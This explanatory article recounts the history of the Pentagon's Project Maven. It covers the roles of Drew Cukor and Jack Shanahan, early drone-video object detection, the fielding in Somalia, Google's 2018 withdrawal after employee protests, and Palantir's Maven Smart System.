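# Drew Cukor and Jack Shanahan, the officers who led Project Maven

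## The two officers and the task they were given

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven, officially called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. It began with the small task of developing software that could pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone video. The data-analysis company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System for the program. That system now serves every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American military operations, and US forces have used it in the 2026 war on Iran.

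Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led the program through its early years. Shanahan was its director and spoke for it in public, while Cukor was its chief and ran the daily work. Shanahan went on to lead the Pentagon office charged with spreading AI across the armed forces. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, later called Cukor the "founding father of AI targeting", according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the program.

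### More video than anyone could watch

The drones that the US military flew against the Islamic State (ISIS) sent back full-motion video of the ground. Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one such drone produced many terabytes a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where he had come from. But most of their work was counting cars or people and typing the totals into PowerPoint or Excel, and most of the data disappeared without anyone having looked at it.

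Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the program's origins in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* and mention a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The department could not solve this problem by hiring. It had taken on analysts as fast as it could for years, and *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Trajectory Magazine's report on a 2017 keynote by Shanahan, called adding 1,000 more neither realistic nor feasible.

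Commercial software could already do part of this work using computer vision, which is machine learning that finds and names objects in still or moving images. The analyst sees a box around an object, with a name such as "truck" and a confidence score. Maven's team had a presentation that illustrated this with a James Bond chase through a market, in which labels like "motorbike" and "basket" appeared on objects as they came into view.

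A program of this kind learns from examples made by data labeling, in which people mark by hand what each image shows. Training then adjusts the program until its output matches their labels. Allen reported that Maven's first training sets took more than 150,000 labeled images and that the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018, because the same truck looks different from another height or angle. The program learns to detect certain kinds of things, called object classes, and cannot name anything outside them. Maven began with 38 object classes, chosen especially for the fight against ISIS, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, a report on a talk that Cukor gave in 2017.

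Both officers thought the algorithm was the smaller part of the problem. In that talk, Cukor described one as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware, and listed what the department still had to assemble around it, from clean data to an interface for the analysts. "Data is everything," Shanahan told the online journal *Over the Horizon* in November 2017. Neither man promised to replace analysts. Cukor hoped each would eventually do two or three times as much work. Shanahan was wary of the word "automate" because he feared that decision makers would pull people out too soon. He wanted analysts to spend the time they saved on harder thinking.

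### Work's memo

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set them the task. He had not fought in Iraq or Afghanistan, and he was focused on China, which had spent ten years studying the weak points in the American way of war, as Manson told The Wire China. He believed that nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the United States ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to do so next. Cukor attended the "Breakfast Club", a group of defense and intelligence officials who met to figure out what this might mean in practice, and Work occasionally joined them.

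Cukor proposed using drone video. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, Work liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

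On April 26, 2017, Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had so far taken only "tentative steps" in AI and had to "move much faster". The team's first task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the handling of full-motion video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS. Work told the team to organize data labeling, to develop, buy or modify algorithms, to find the computing power, and to build the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The team was to start with detecting and classifying objects. If that went well, it was to take similar technology into other areas of defense intelligence and absorb the AI projects already under way there.

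The under secretary of defense for intelligence would oversee the team, along with a steering group that included members from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the department's legal office. But the team reported directly to Work every month, and he wanted the first update by May 1, five days after he signed the memo.

Maven started with six people. Allen wrote that none of them was an expert in AI or even in computer science, so they first had to find partners who were, and win over the drone analysts who would have to use the product. The project's initial cost was about $70 million. Congress had not yet transferred the money when *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) described the plan that June. Maven's cost since then is not public because its budget is classified.

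Video analysis was a deliberately cautious choice. Experts from industry and universities had advised the department to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. A program that miscounts parked cars does little harm. Allen, who reported this advice and approved of it, also saw that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked, where a mistake could do serious harm.

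Manson writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to go beyond counting cars and use AI to help target people and objects. She also told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. That second claim looks too strong, because Shanahan used the word in his interview with OTH less than seven months after the memo. He said that fixing detected objects to map coordinates would "allow for targeting and other operational activities", and he named targeting among the problems the team would turn to after video. Cukor had told an audience that year that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", which is compatible with wanting it to help people select them. So the larger aim appeared in print early, in a small military journal, though Work had left it out of the memo.

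### Who did what

Work assigned the directorship to the director for defense intelligence (warfighter support), a post Shanahan held. Shanahan had other duties, but he was the senior officer in charge of Maven and promoted it publicly, giving the keynote and sitting for interviews. Air University's *Project Maven industry day pursues artificial intelligence for DoD challenges* records that he presented the project to more than 300 people from companies and universities at an industry day in October 2017. He liked to describe Maven as a pilot project, a "spark" that would start the use of AI across the rest of the department.

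In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Justin Hendrix that Cukor "led the real doing of it". By her account, he also supplied much of the vision, from the choice of computer vision for the pilot to the single display for all intelligence that became the Maven Smart System.

Others can claim some of the credit for starting Maven. Cukor's deputy was Joseph Larson, a Marine reserve officer. According to his biography at Stanford Law School, Larson led the original working group on AI, which took its recommendations to Work and was then reassigned by him to form the Maven team. Shanahan told OTH that Maven already existed as a project on overhead imagery under Will Roper, head of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, and that his own people joined Roper's in the work. Manson's version relies on long conversations with Cukor. The accounts fit together if Cukor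 picked the problem and pushed it hardest but did not invent the whole project, which is probably the fairest description.

### Where their views came from

Cukor spent more than 25 years in the Marine Corps and deployed to the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to FedScoop's *Head of Project Maven to depart for JPMorgan Chase & Co*. He was an intelligence officer, and his complaint was always about the tools. A few months after the attacks of September 2001, he and a young Marine flew to Kandahar by helicopter with a computer that took up its own seat. It held Excel tables of al-Qaeda names and PowerPoint diagrams of their connections. Cukor found the computer useful mainly as a heater in the room where they worked, whose windows had been blown in by the fighting.

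Cukor was most infuriated by the state of the records on roadside bombs, the main cause of American deaths and maimings in those wars. He could not get regular, usable information about past incidents, Manson told Hendrix, because he was working from analog records and outdated programs. In 2011 he helped bring Palantir's software to Afghanistan to combine such records. Kraus writes that the combined data at one point showed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. Cukor became convinced that the United States had excellent weapons but poor means of knowing where to point them, and that the military should treat software as one of its main tools of war, a change he thought would take twenty years.

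Shanahan joined the Air Force in 1984 and logged more than 2,800 hours as a navigator in F-4 and F-15E fighters and the RC-135, a reconnaissance plane. He later commanded the 25th Air Force, which was responsible for intelligence and surveillance, the kind of organization that was now overwhelmed by video. From his flying experience, he expected analysts to keep staring at the screen for the first couple of months, even though the algorithm was already doing the job. He told OTH that aircrew had been just as stubborn about the head-up display, which puts flight data in the pilot's line of sight, but "that lasted for about an hour".

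### After Maven

Shanahan became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon founded in 2018. He has since retired from the Air Force and is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026).

Cukor ran Maven until late 2021, then led the AI transformation of the bank JPMorgan Chase. He later moved to TWG Global, the holding company of the investors Mark Walter and Thomas Tull. When he published *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation* (2026) in *Fortune* this May, he signed it as president of TWG AI, a firm that advises on AI strategy.

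In March 2025 Palantir and Cukor's employer, TWG Global, announced a joint venture to sell AI to banks, insurers and other financial firms, and named Cukor among its leaders, alongside Karp. Elon Musk's xAI joined them that May in an offering that, according to the three companies, TWG had developed under Cukor's direction. Manson points out that Cukor never went to work for Palantir and that his present job is in finance, not defense. But he is a business partner of the company he brought into Maven after Google's withdrawal, and his *Fortune* article, which holds Maven up as the model for companies adopting AI, does not mention the venture.

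### What there is to go on

Shanahan has talked about Maven in public since its first months, so we can check what he thought in 2017 against what he said then, but he was promoting the program at the time. Cukor gave occasional talks but otherwise kept quiet until March 2026, when he gave an interview for *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026). The *Fortune* article followed in May.

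Most of what outsiders know about Cukor therefore comes from Manson. She asked for almost a year before he agreed to meet her, in mid-2024, in an emptied office café at JPMorgan. He barely let her take notes at that first meeting, but afterward they spoke every Friday for a year. He told her his aims and his reasons for them but never gave her operational details, so for those she relied on hundreds of interviews with other people. She also saw some papers, including a 2017 draft in which Cukor argued that government should help venture capitalists make money from their AI investments.

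Almost nobody can check her work against the files, because Maven has for years been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Kraus says her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view, though he finds that the book is neutral in tone and presents conflicting versions side by side. The book does not flatter Cukor, whom one early member of the team calls "a psychopath ... in the best way". It is more reliable on what the team did, for which she had many witnesses, than on what Cukor intended in 2017, for which she depends heavily on his memory seven or more years later. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Hart portray Cukor more warmly and describe the complaints against him to the Pentagon's inspector general as unfounded.

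## Fielding the first algorithms in 2017

In July 2017 Cukor told a technology conference that Maven would have algorithms running on government systems by the end of the year. His team was then still cleaning its video and buying computers, and had not yet chosen the companies that would write the algorithms. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," he said, according to the Department of Defense. An algorithm has to be trained on the buyer's own data and needs more work once it is in use. So Cukor laid out a sequence: prepare the data, get the computing power to train on it, have vendors compete, put their algorithms on a working system and keep improving them there. He thought it would take about 36 months to get all of this running smoothly together.

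In a traditional Pentagon purchase, each organization finishes its step before the next one starts, and the process takes years. Maven ran the steps at the same time. According to Allen, the team built early algorithms with unfinished data on unfinished computers and showed them to drone analysts, who could tell the developers when they were on the wrong track.

### Tapes, hard drives and camels

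The military had tens of thousands of hours of drone video from real missions, so Shanahan expected the first step to be easier than it was. "We had to physically go out and pick tapes up," he told the trade publication Breaking Defense in 2019. Units had stored much of the video for a while and then dumped it.

Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, described how the team collected video for the developers in Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* (2020). The military kept its data in separate stores at different classification levels, and no network connected them, so the team bought large hard drives and mailed them to units in the field. The units copied their best video onto the drives and sent them to Tampa, Florida. Staff there loaded the files onto one system, selected the useful ones, moved those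 to a second system for labeling, and copied the results back onto portable drives for the developers. At any moment, fifty or more drives were in transit around the world.

Manson gave a harsher account, telling The Wire China that the team had several years of old footage, kept in cupboards, that it could not use with current systems. She said the team saw it as part of Maven's achievement that different groups let it collect a steady supply of data, such as video from helicopters. At least some of the archive must have been usable, though, because Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the first algorithms trained on thousands of hours of it.

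Shanahan said public image collections were too clean to serve as a substitute, because an algorithm trained only on clear pictures fails in smoke, haze or fog. It also fails on things that rarely appear in its training data. He gave the example of a camel, which is a lumpy shape from 10,000 feet and which the team may not have had enough pictures of. Women in full-length burkas caused the same problem in Afghanistan, he recalled in a 2020 talk that Steve Blank summarized in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*. The team also tried using an algorithm trained on ordinary video to analyze infrared, which did not work.

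Shanahan took these lessons to the JAIC, where he wanted to build a "common foundation", a shared store of usable data and proven algorithms, so that the next team would not have to start with data mailed on hard drives. Some people urged him to impose a single data standard on the whole department, but he refused because it already had more than a thousand and did not enforce them all. He preferred a few light rules for metadata, the tags that describe what a file contains. He also wanted the managers of weapons programs to look after data throughout a weapon's life, as they do with hardware. The foundation depended on a department-wide cloud that did not yet exist, and in 2020 he was still saying that the JAIC was building the foundation.

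### Who should label the images?

Cukor called the cleaning and labeling of data "inherently governmental", a term that US contracting rules use for work that only government employees may do. He had a large group of analysts and engineers going through the video. He also hired a labeling company to supply software and training so that the military's own people could do the labeling.

Analysts from the intelligence agencies helped a lot, but Shanahan said the team "never got the numbers we needed" and had to bring in contractors. Manson reports that the volunteers from the armed services were inconsistent and not skilled enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of commercial labelers, with mixed results. It could not send the work to cheap labor abroad, as a technology company might, because the video showed real operations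 and only Americans with security clearances could see it. Someone had to remove the most sensitive and graphic scenes before even those contractors could see the video.

If the count was still near 150,000 images when Allen wrote on December 21, 2017, the team had to label more than 20,000 new images a day to reach its goal of one million by the end of January. Labeling has remained expensive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labeling alone, according to Manson.

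### Computers and a contest

Training an algorithm takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and graphics processors can do many of them at once. The department had spent billions of dollars moving to the cloud, but Allen found that none of that infrastructure suited this work, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors. Shanahan said in his November 2017 interview with OTH that the military had been buying clouds for storing data, while AI needed clouds made for computing with it.

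Both men wanted to get the algorithms from industry. Cukor called commercial computer vision "frankly … stunning" and put the previous year's investment in it at $36 billion. He warned that nobody sold a finished "black box" that would do what the government needed, so companies would have to work alongside his team. Shanahan had first looked inside the department, where he found excellent research in the military laboratories but nothing he could put in front of an analyst soon. Advisers told him to consider how much video YouTube takes in every day.

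He then set up a contest that he called "Darwinism", in which four start-ups, two of them from Silicon Valley, each wrote an algorithm using the same data. Any difference in the results therefore had to come from the companies' methods. The four algorithms came out quite different, and Shanahan planned to keep the ones that did poorly on drone video in reserve for other problems. The team also hired larger companies, including Google and Microsoft. Kraus writes that Cukor gave some of the vendors a book about civilians who had rescued Yazidi women from ISIS, because he believed that better intelligence from AI might have made an American rescue possible.

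In Over the Horizon's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 2* (2018), Shanahan said that the team had stayed within the normal defense procurement rules. He had special powers to buy quickly but had not yet needed them. He credited Cukor, an intelligence officer who also held the top level of certification in acquisition. Cukor knew the rules well enough to challenge people who wrongly told him that something was not allowed.

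Manson told Hendrix that Cukor's rule was "If it breaks the law, don't do it", but that he minded less about breaking internal policy. Manson added that some of his team said they cut corners wherever they could. Much of what slowed them was the many security safeguards and internal checks that software has to pass before it can run on military systems. Those checks also protect systems that people depend on in combat, so cutting corners was riskier than Shanahan's description of the contracting suggests.

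The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the team had supervised its contracts properly but had never documented how, so that knowledge could be lost when people left. The evaluation covers contracts from September 2018 to February 2020, so it does not establish what happened in 2017.

### Three sprints

Shanahan planned to field the technology in three sprints. The first would cover few object classes and few types of drone, with modest performance requirements, and all of these would increase greatly by the third. He told OTH that he planned on the first algorithms "not being exactly right". He called the approach "prototype warfare". One reason for it was that he expected any algorithm to be out of date after about six months, so a team that spent two years perfecting one would deliver something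 obsolete.

Manson counts Cukor's push to use minimally tested systems in active wars among his most controversial decisions. Cukor argued that there was no other way to improve the technology or build its users' trust and know-how. Shanahan agreed about the users, and said in 2020 that AI is just science fiction to them until they can try it. He also thought that they should decide when a tool was good enough. In Blank's paraphrase, Shanahan saw his role as "top cover for the disrupter", a fair summary of how the two men divided the work.

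Project Maven first fielded its algorithms with the ScanEagle, a small drone, because no large program office could refuse. The ScanEagle was not a "program of record", meaning a program with its own formal requirements and funding. The Distributed Common Ground System, which the services use to process most of their intelligence, was a billion-dollar program whose managers did not want a start-up's algorithm to break it. Shanahan said that the military was "dropping algorithms into programs that were never built for AI" and guaranteed that there would be setbacks.

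Delivering algorithms for the larger Predator and Reaper drones took longer than he had hoped. In November 2017 he expected to deliver them the following spring, but by December he was aiming for the summer. In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, who worked on Maven, said only that delivery would come later that year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018). The software spread to new sites much faster, reaching more than 60 during 2018, according to Kraus.

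### Somalia

Maven met its deadline in early December 2017. The first use was almost certainly in Africa, although Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Shanahan had told OTH a few weeks earlier that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa, and Floyd later confirmed that Maven had been running there since December. Shanahan also told Government Executive that the algorithms had trained on video from the Middle East and that the place where they were now in use looked different, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Manson identifies the site as Baledogle, a base in Somalia.

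She gives two reasons for the choice. A failure in Somalia would upset fewer people, and a team member happened to know a commander there, which mattered because the armed services were resisting the project.

The team paired the software with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated the coordinates of each boxed object and showed it on a map. Analysts had been doing that by hand. But the boxes flickered because the algorithm examined each video frame separately and might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next.

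Even an accurate algorithm can make the box blink. Suppose the video runs at 30 frames a second and the algorithm detects the truck in 90% of them. The box is then missing from about three frames every second. If each frame were independent, only about 4% of seconds (0.9^30) would have no gap. Even at 98% per frame, the box would blink in almost half of all seconds. In real video, neighboring frames look alike, so misses tend to come in runs and the box can vanish for longer.

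The usual remedy is to track the object from frame to frame and keep the box in place through short gaps. Shanahan told Government Executive that Maven's software did track objects, but Shultz and Clarke list tracking among the features the first users were still asking for.

The software also marked everything it could, whether or not anyone cared about it. The analysts found all this distracting, and they very quickly stopped using the software and disconnected it.

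Maven then sent someone experienced in watching drone video. This person helped the analysts with their work for free and gradually got them to try the tool again and adjust it. Some of the changes were to the display. An outline, for example, leaves a person visible, while a solid blob can hide something on his shoulder, such as a weapon. Later, during a live raid, the algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no one watching had seen. Even the contractor whose job was to promote Maven had doubted that it would ever work, Manson said, but the detection began to change minds.

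It was one case, and Kraus adds that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. A tool with that many errors can still be useful to an analyst searching for people who might ambush a raid, because the analyst can dismiss a false detection at a glance, while missing a person could get someone killed. Those error rates would be far more dangerous if someone relied on the label to decide what a person was, and Shultz and Clarke report that the early algorithms had trouble telling men, women and children apart.

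### Was it a success?

Less than three weeks after the first use, Allen called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and wrote that its military users were praising it strongly. According to official figures that Government Executive reported at the time, the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team updated them six times in that period.

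Later accounts give a lower initial accuracy. Shultz and Clarke put it at around 50%, with many false detections, and Shanahan told Breaking Defense in 2019 that it had been about 50-50. Shultz and Clarke also write that the first users, from a naval special warfare group, were not immediately impressed but could see the potential. Clarke commanded Maven's main partner organization and his article is friendly to the project, so this admission is more credible.

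The numbers may measure different things. If ten trucks are in view and the software draws sixteen boxes, eight of them around trucks, it has found 80% of the trucks, but half of its boxes are wrong. Government Executive does not explain what its 80% figure measured. Manson found that the team also struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, because it had no measurement of how well human analysts did.

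The team did make rapid updates, but they were hard to repeat. Floyd described a button labelled "Train AI", which let users start to correct the algorithm themselves, and he thought an 80% tool with a good user guide was enough to begin with. Shultz and Clarke say that early attempts to retrain algorithms at remote bases had many shortcomings and that fitting the algorithms into older systems worked badly. In his 2020 talk, Shanahan was proud that the first updates had come out in four to five months. This seems inconsistent with the earlier count of six in about a week, unless he meant full new versions and that count referred to adjustments made on the spot. He had also learned that users who saw no update within six months became "cynical and disillusioned".

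The lessons from Somalia did not carry over either. When Maven used its algorithms in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green instead of desert, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, they could not recognize tanks, or anything in snow, until the vendors retrained them on new pictures.

As Allen could see in December 2017, a team that began with six people had put commercial-style AI into a combat theater in under eight months, and hardly anything else in the Pentagon moved that fast. But the first users of the tool he called "game-changing" soon switched it off. Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky for years" after the breakthrough in Somalia. This experience supports Cukor's argument for early fielding fairly well, since a test score would not have revealed how the flicker problem affected analysts. But early fielding worked because Maven sent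 a person to sit with the analysts, without whom the software would have stayed disconnected.

### What to do with the time

Cukor hoped Maven would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, but Shanahan wanted analysts to use the time it saved to question their own conclusions and consider contrary views. Shanahan told Defense One in May 2017 that Maven would find "the juicy parts" of the video. According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022), teams of three had done this first pass. Shanahan did not think anyone had ever shown "a people savings" from such technology.

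These aims are partly compatible. So much video went unwatched that the military could triple each analyst's output and still need every analyst. But an analyst who saves an hour can spend it either watching another drone's video or thinking about what the first video showed, and a commander who needs more intelligence will usually ask for more video. Cukor's goal is also much easier to measure, which gives it an advantage in any large organization.

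Neither man got what he wanted in the first months. The analysts in Somalia kept watching the screen, as Shanahan had predicted, but they had a better reason than habit. In 2020 Shultz and Clarke reported that the algorithms had improved and that Maven was making it easier to get information from the drone to the soldier. They wrote that it had not replaced the analyst, and they gave no figure for the hours it saved.

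## Google's withdrawal and the turn to Palantir

By the time analysts in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms, Google was already working on others. Cukor regarded the company as the "global A team", Manson told Hendrix, and he had first approached its best researchers. He got no answer from DeepMind, its London laboratory, and had no luck with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. That left Google Cloud, which sells computing services and was looking for customers.

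Shanahan later said that Google joined around October 2017, two months after the four start-ups. In the 2021 podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, he called this "a stunning development" because nobody had expected Maven to get Google as a partner.

Google wrote computer vision algorithms to find and classify objects in drone video. It was also supposed to produce a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show where those objects were. According to Bateman and Manson, Cukor pictured a white dot on this map that a user could click to get its coordinates and then target. Some of his team disagreed with him about building it.

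Outsiders heard little about this. In November 2017 Shanahan told OTH that "one of the best big known internet data companies" was helping with Gorgon Stare, an airborne camera that films more ground than analysts can watch. He did not name the company, but the timing suggests it was Google.

### The protest

Google's employees found out about the company's work on Project Maven in 2018. Thousands signed a petition that spring calling for an end to the work, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. A former Army officer, writing on a Harvard website, put the number at more than 4,000. The signers objected to Google's involvement in "the business of war" and reminded executives of the company's old motto, "Don't be evil".

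A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that alarm spread as people heard "drones", thought of machine learning and automatic target recognition, and soon believed that they were "enabling targeted killing". The former employee also described a division between executives, who answer to shareholders and wanted Pentagon contracts, and the staff who had to build the technology and felt "morally complicit".

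In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them.

But the military went on using Google's algorithms for about a year and a half after the employees had apparently won. Kraus writes that the algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that the team then kept using them with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

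Pentagon officials were frustrated, and some were angry. The department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative", according to an internal memo sent to about 50 defense officials on June 28. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about companies that worked hard to get into the Chinese market but would not work for the US military. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued that the military would use AI whatever Google did. If the best engineers refused, he said, the department would pay less capable people for a worse product, and their mistakes could endanger troops.

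More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's work. Meanwhile, the department tried to improve the image of its AI program. It gave the new JAIC, under Shanahan, humanitarian missions first, starting with natural disaster response. It also asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel that included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to draw up ethical principles.

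### Shanahan's explanations

Shanahan gave his fullest account of Google's withdrawal on November 5, 2019, on stage with Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs. He blamed a lack of transparency, according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*. He said neither Google nor the department had paid attention to how the public saw Maven, and "wild stories" had spread about what it was. He said Maven "was not controversial to me" and complained that anyone who looked it up now found the word "controversial" in front of its name.

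He thought the biggest lesson might be that each side needed to talk about what it was trying to achieve. He called the episode a "canary in a coal mine". If it had not happened to Maven, he said, it would have happened to someone else, and he was glad it had not come on the verge of a conflict, when the department would have been asking for help. He had no complaint about Google's work, and said its senior leaders and engineers had given Maven "tremendous support". Some of the engineers, he said, had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues for it.

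Breaking Defense (2019) covered the same event and reported that Shanahan put more of the blame for the lack of transparency on Google. He said the government had been willing to talk, and that the public misunderstood the project because Google was at first reluctant to discuss its part in it. His interview with OTH partly supports this, since he talked freely about Maven and left out only the company's name. But officials read in the June 2018 memo that their own department had been unprepared, so Google's silence can only be part of the explanation.

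Walker, however, said Google had pressed "the reset button" until it could develop its own AI principles and review process, and that the decision concerned one contract, not military work in general. The first explanation does not quite fit the dates, because Google had its principles within a week of the announcement and still let the contract run out the following year. The review process may have taken longer, but the employees' protest explains the decision better.

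Shanahan's emphasis changed later. In the account of his October 2020 talk at Stanford, Blank used the phrase "on both sides" in his introduction to describe the lessons, though the idea is sometimes given as a summary of Shanahan's view. Blank's examples were transparency and the separate divisions that companies once kept for government work. He took different points from Shanahan's talk, mainly about speed and users.

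In the 2021 podcast Shanahan said "we made a lot of mistakes", but he was talking about Maven as a start-up and did not connect the mistakes with Google. He told ITIF that Google's engineers on the project were "world class" and "not the ones protesting", and that the protesters were in a different part of the company. He did not return to transparency, which he had called perhaps the biggest lesson two years earlier, but the omission may mean little because this was a short answer in a friendly interview. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but the later one makes the protest sound like trouble from people who had nothing to do with the work, which leaves the Pentagon less to learn from it.

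### Was the work for killing?

The protesters mainly objected that their work would help the military kill people. Shanahan replied in 2019 that Maven was "not a weapons project", which did not directly address whether it would help the military kill people.

The two officers' statements about targeting in 2017 are compatible with each other and with Manson's view that AI-assisted targeting was the aim from the start. Cukor had ruled out only machines that select targets themselves, and only for the near future, while Shanahan's remark about map coordinates concerned helping people aim. An analyst can see from a box on a screen that there is a truck in the video, but someone with a weapon needs the truck's coordinates. People familiar with the program told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select them or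 order strikes.

Shanahan's description of Maven as "not a weapons project" is harder to defend, because it was accurate about the first product but misleading about where the project was going. The first product analyzed video from unarmed drones, according to Breaking Defense, which noted that the analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. But the Predator and Reaper drones that were next on Maven's list can carry missiles. In 2017 Cukor had said that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", according to the Department of Defense. Shanahan told OTH that he hoped the department would never again produce a weapons system without AI built into it. Manson found that even at the beginning the team was trying to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles.

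Manson also recalls unnamed people saying publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. That claim was false, as Shanahan's interview made clear, and she calls the campaigners' worries "well-founded". Even the former Army officer on the Harvard site, who had selected targets from drone video and sympathized with Maven, wrote that its AI was there to distinguish legitimate targets from possible collateral damage. That purpose is humane, but it is part of deciding whom to strike.

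More openness would have answered the protesters who believed that Google was building a machine to pick people and kill them, because Google was not doing that. But it would not have satisfied those who objected to taking part in killing at all. A full account would have included the white dot and what the user could do after clicking on it, which they would have found worse than the rumors. If the Pentagon had been completely frank in 2017, it would quite possibly have lost Google before anyone signed a contract.

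Openness would at least have let the engineers decide whether to take part. Technology companies later moved toward this by keeping government work in one part of the business and telling employees who disliked it that they could work elsewhere. Manson says this satisfied only some of them.

The department did not become much more open about Maven either. Kraus writes that Maven's exemption from Freedom of Information Act requests began not long after the Google controversy. The Center for Public Integrity reported that officials had been privately discussing how to make it clearer to the military's weapons engineers that Pentagon policy did not ban autonomy in weapons. The dispute with Google halted that discussion, at least for a time.

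Maven's supporters also argued on moral grounds that better intelligence would save civilians. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, one team member wrote on LinkedIn that they would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed Maven. Maven had no part in that strike. His claim assumes that Google's departure seriously delayed Maven and that a better detector would have stopped the people who ordered the strike, but he could not show either. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this complaint is unfair, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he agrees that nobody knows whether automating war will kill fewer civilians overall.

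### Cukor's call to Palantir

Cukor still had nobody to build his map. He called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and said, "It's been a minute, can I come see you?" Then he flew out to make his pitch.

Cukor had known Palantir since about 2009, when a more junior Marine introduced them after sending the company some of his papers on how to get more out of military data. Palantir courted such officers. It looked for support on the front lines rather than among the top brass, and often hired from the middle ranks.

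Cukor asked Palantir for a display that would take in every intelligence feed and show the results on a "single pane of glass". Palantir saw itself as a data-analysis company and did not want to make what Manson calls "a fancy user interface", so Cukor had to persuade it. But the company had good reason to listen. In 2016 it had sued the Army for a chance at its contracts, and the suit succeeded but made Palantir enemies. By Manson's account, Palantir was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract.

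Palantir spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with others, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Some competitors dropped out, and Palantir's prototype gradually won out and became the Maven Smart System.

Until then, most users had seen Maven's detections inside the programs they already used to watch drone video. The new system gave Maven its own display, which Cukor meant for the people running operations. He had long wanted to bypass the intelligence organizations that stood between the data and the fighting units. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the system could help directly with targeting. General Chris Donahue, who later commanded the corps, readily agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

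Palantir was an awkward partner. Its font and branding kept turning up in the project, and even its supporters at the Pentagon had to remind it that this was a Pentagon program. Cukor told the company that people found it extremely arrogant and that it should tone things down. Jain then went around the department on what he called a listening tour and others called an apology tour.

Palantir earned little from Maven at first. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). One former member of Cukor's team told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

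Cukor also took Palantir's side on who should own the software. The Pentagon usually expects to own the intellectual property in research it pays for. Cukor argued that companies like Palantir had already spent years and billions of dollars developing their products, and would stay away if they had to hand them over. His rule was that the vendor kept its platform and the government got the rights to whatever the vendor configured on top of it. This probably helped attract commercial companies, but the government cannot simply take the Maven Smart System to another supplier, because Palantir owns the underlying platform. Bateman, who used to work at the Pentagon, worries that the company has become too central to replace. Someone else took the opposite view, telling Manson that the government eventually has to choose a supplier and stay with it.

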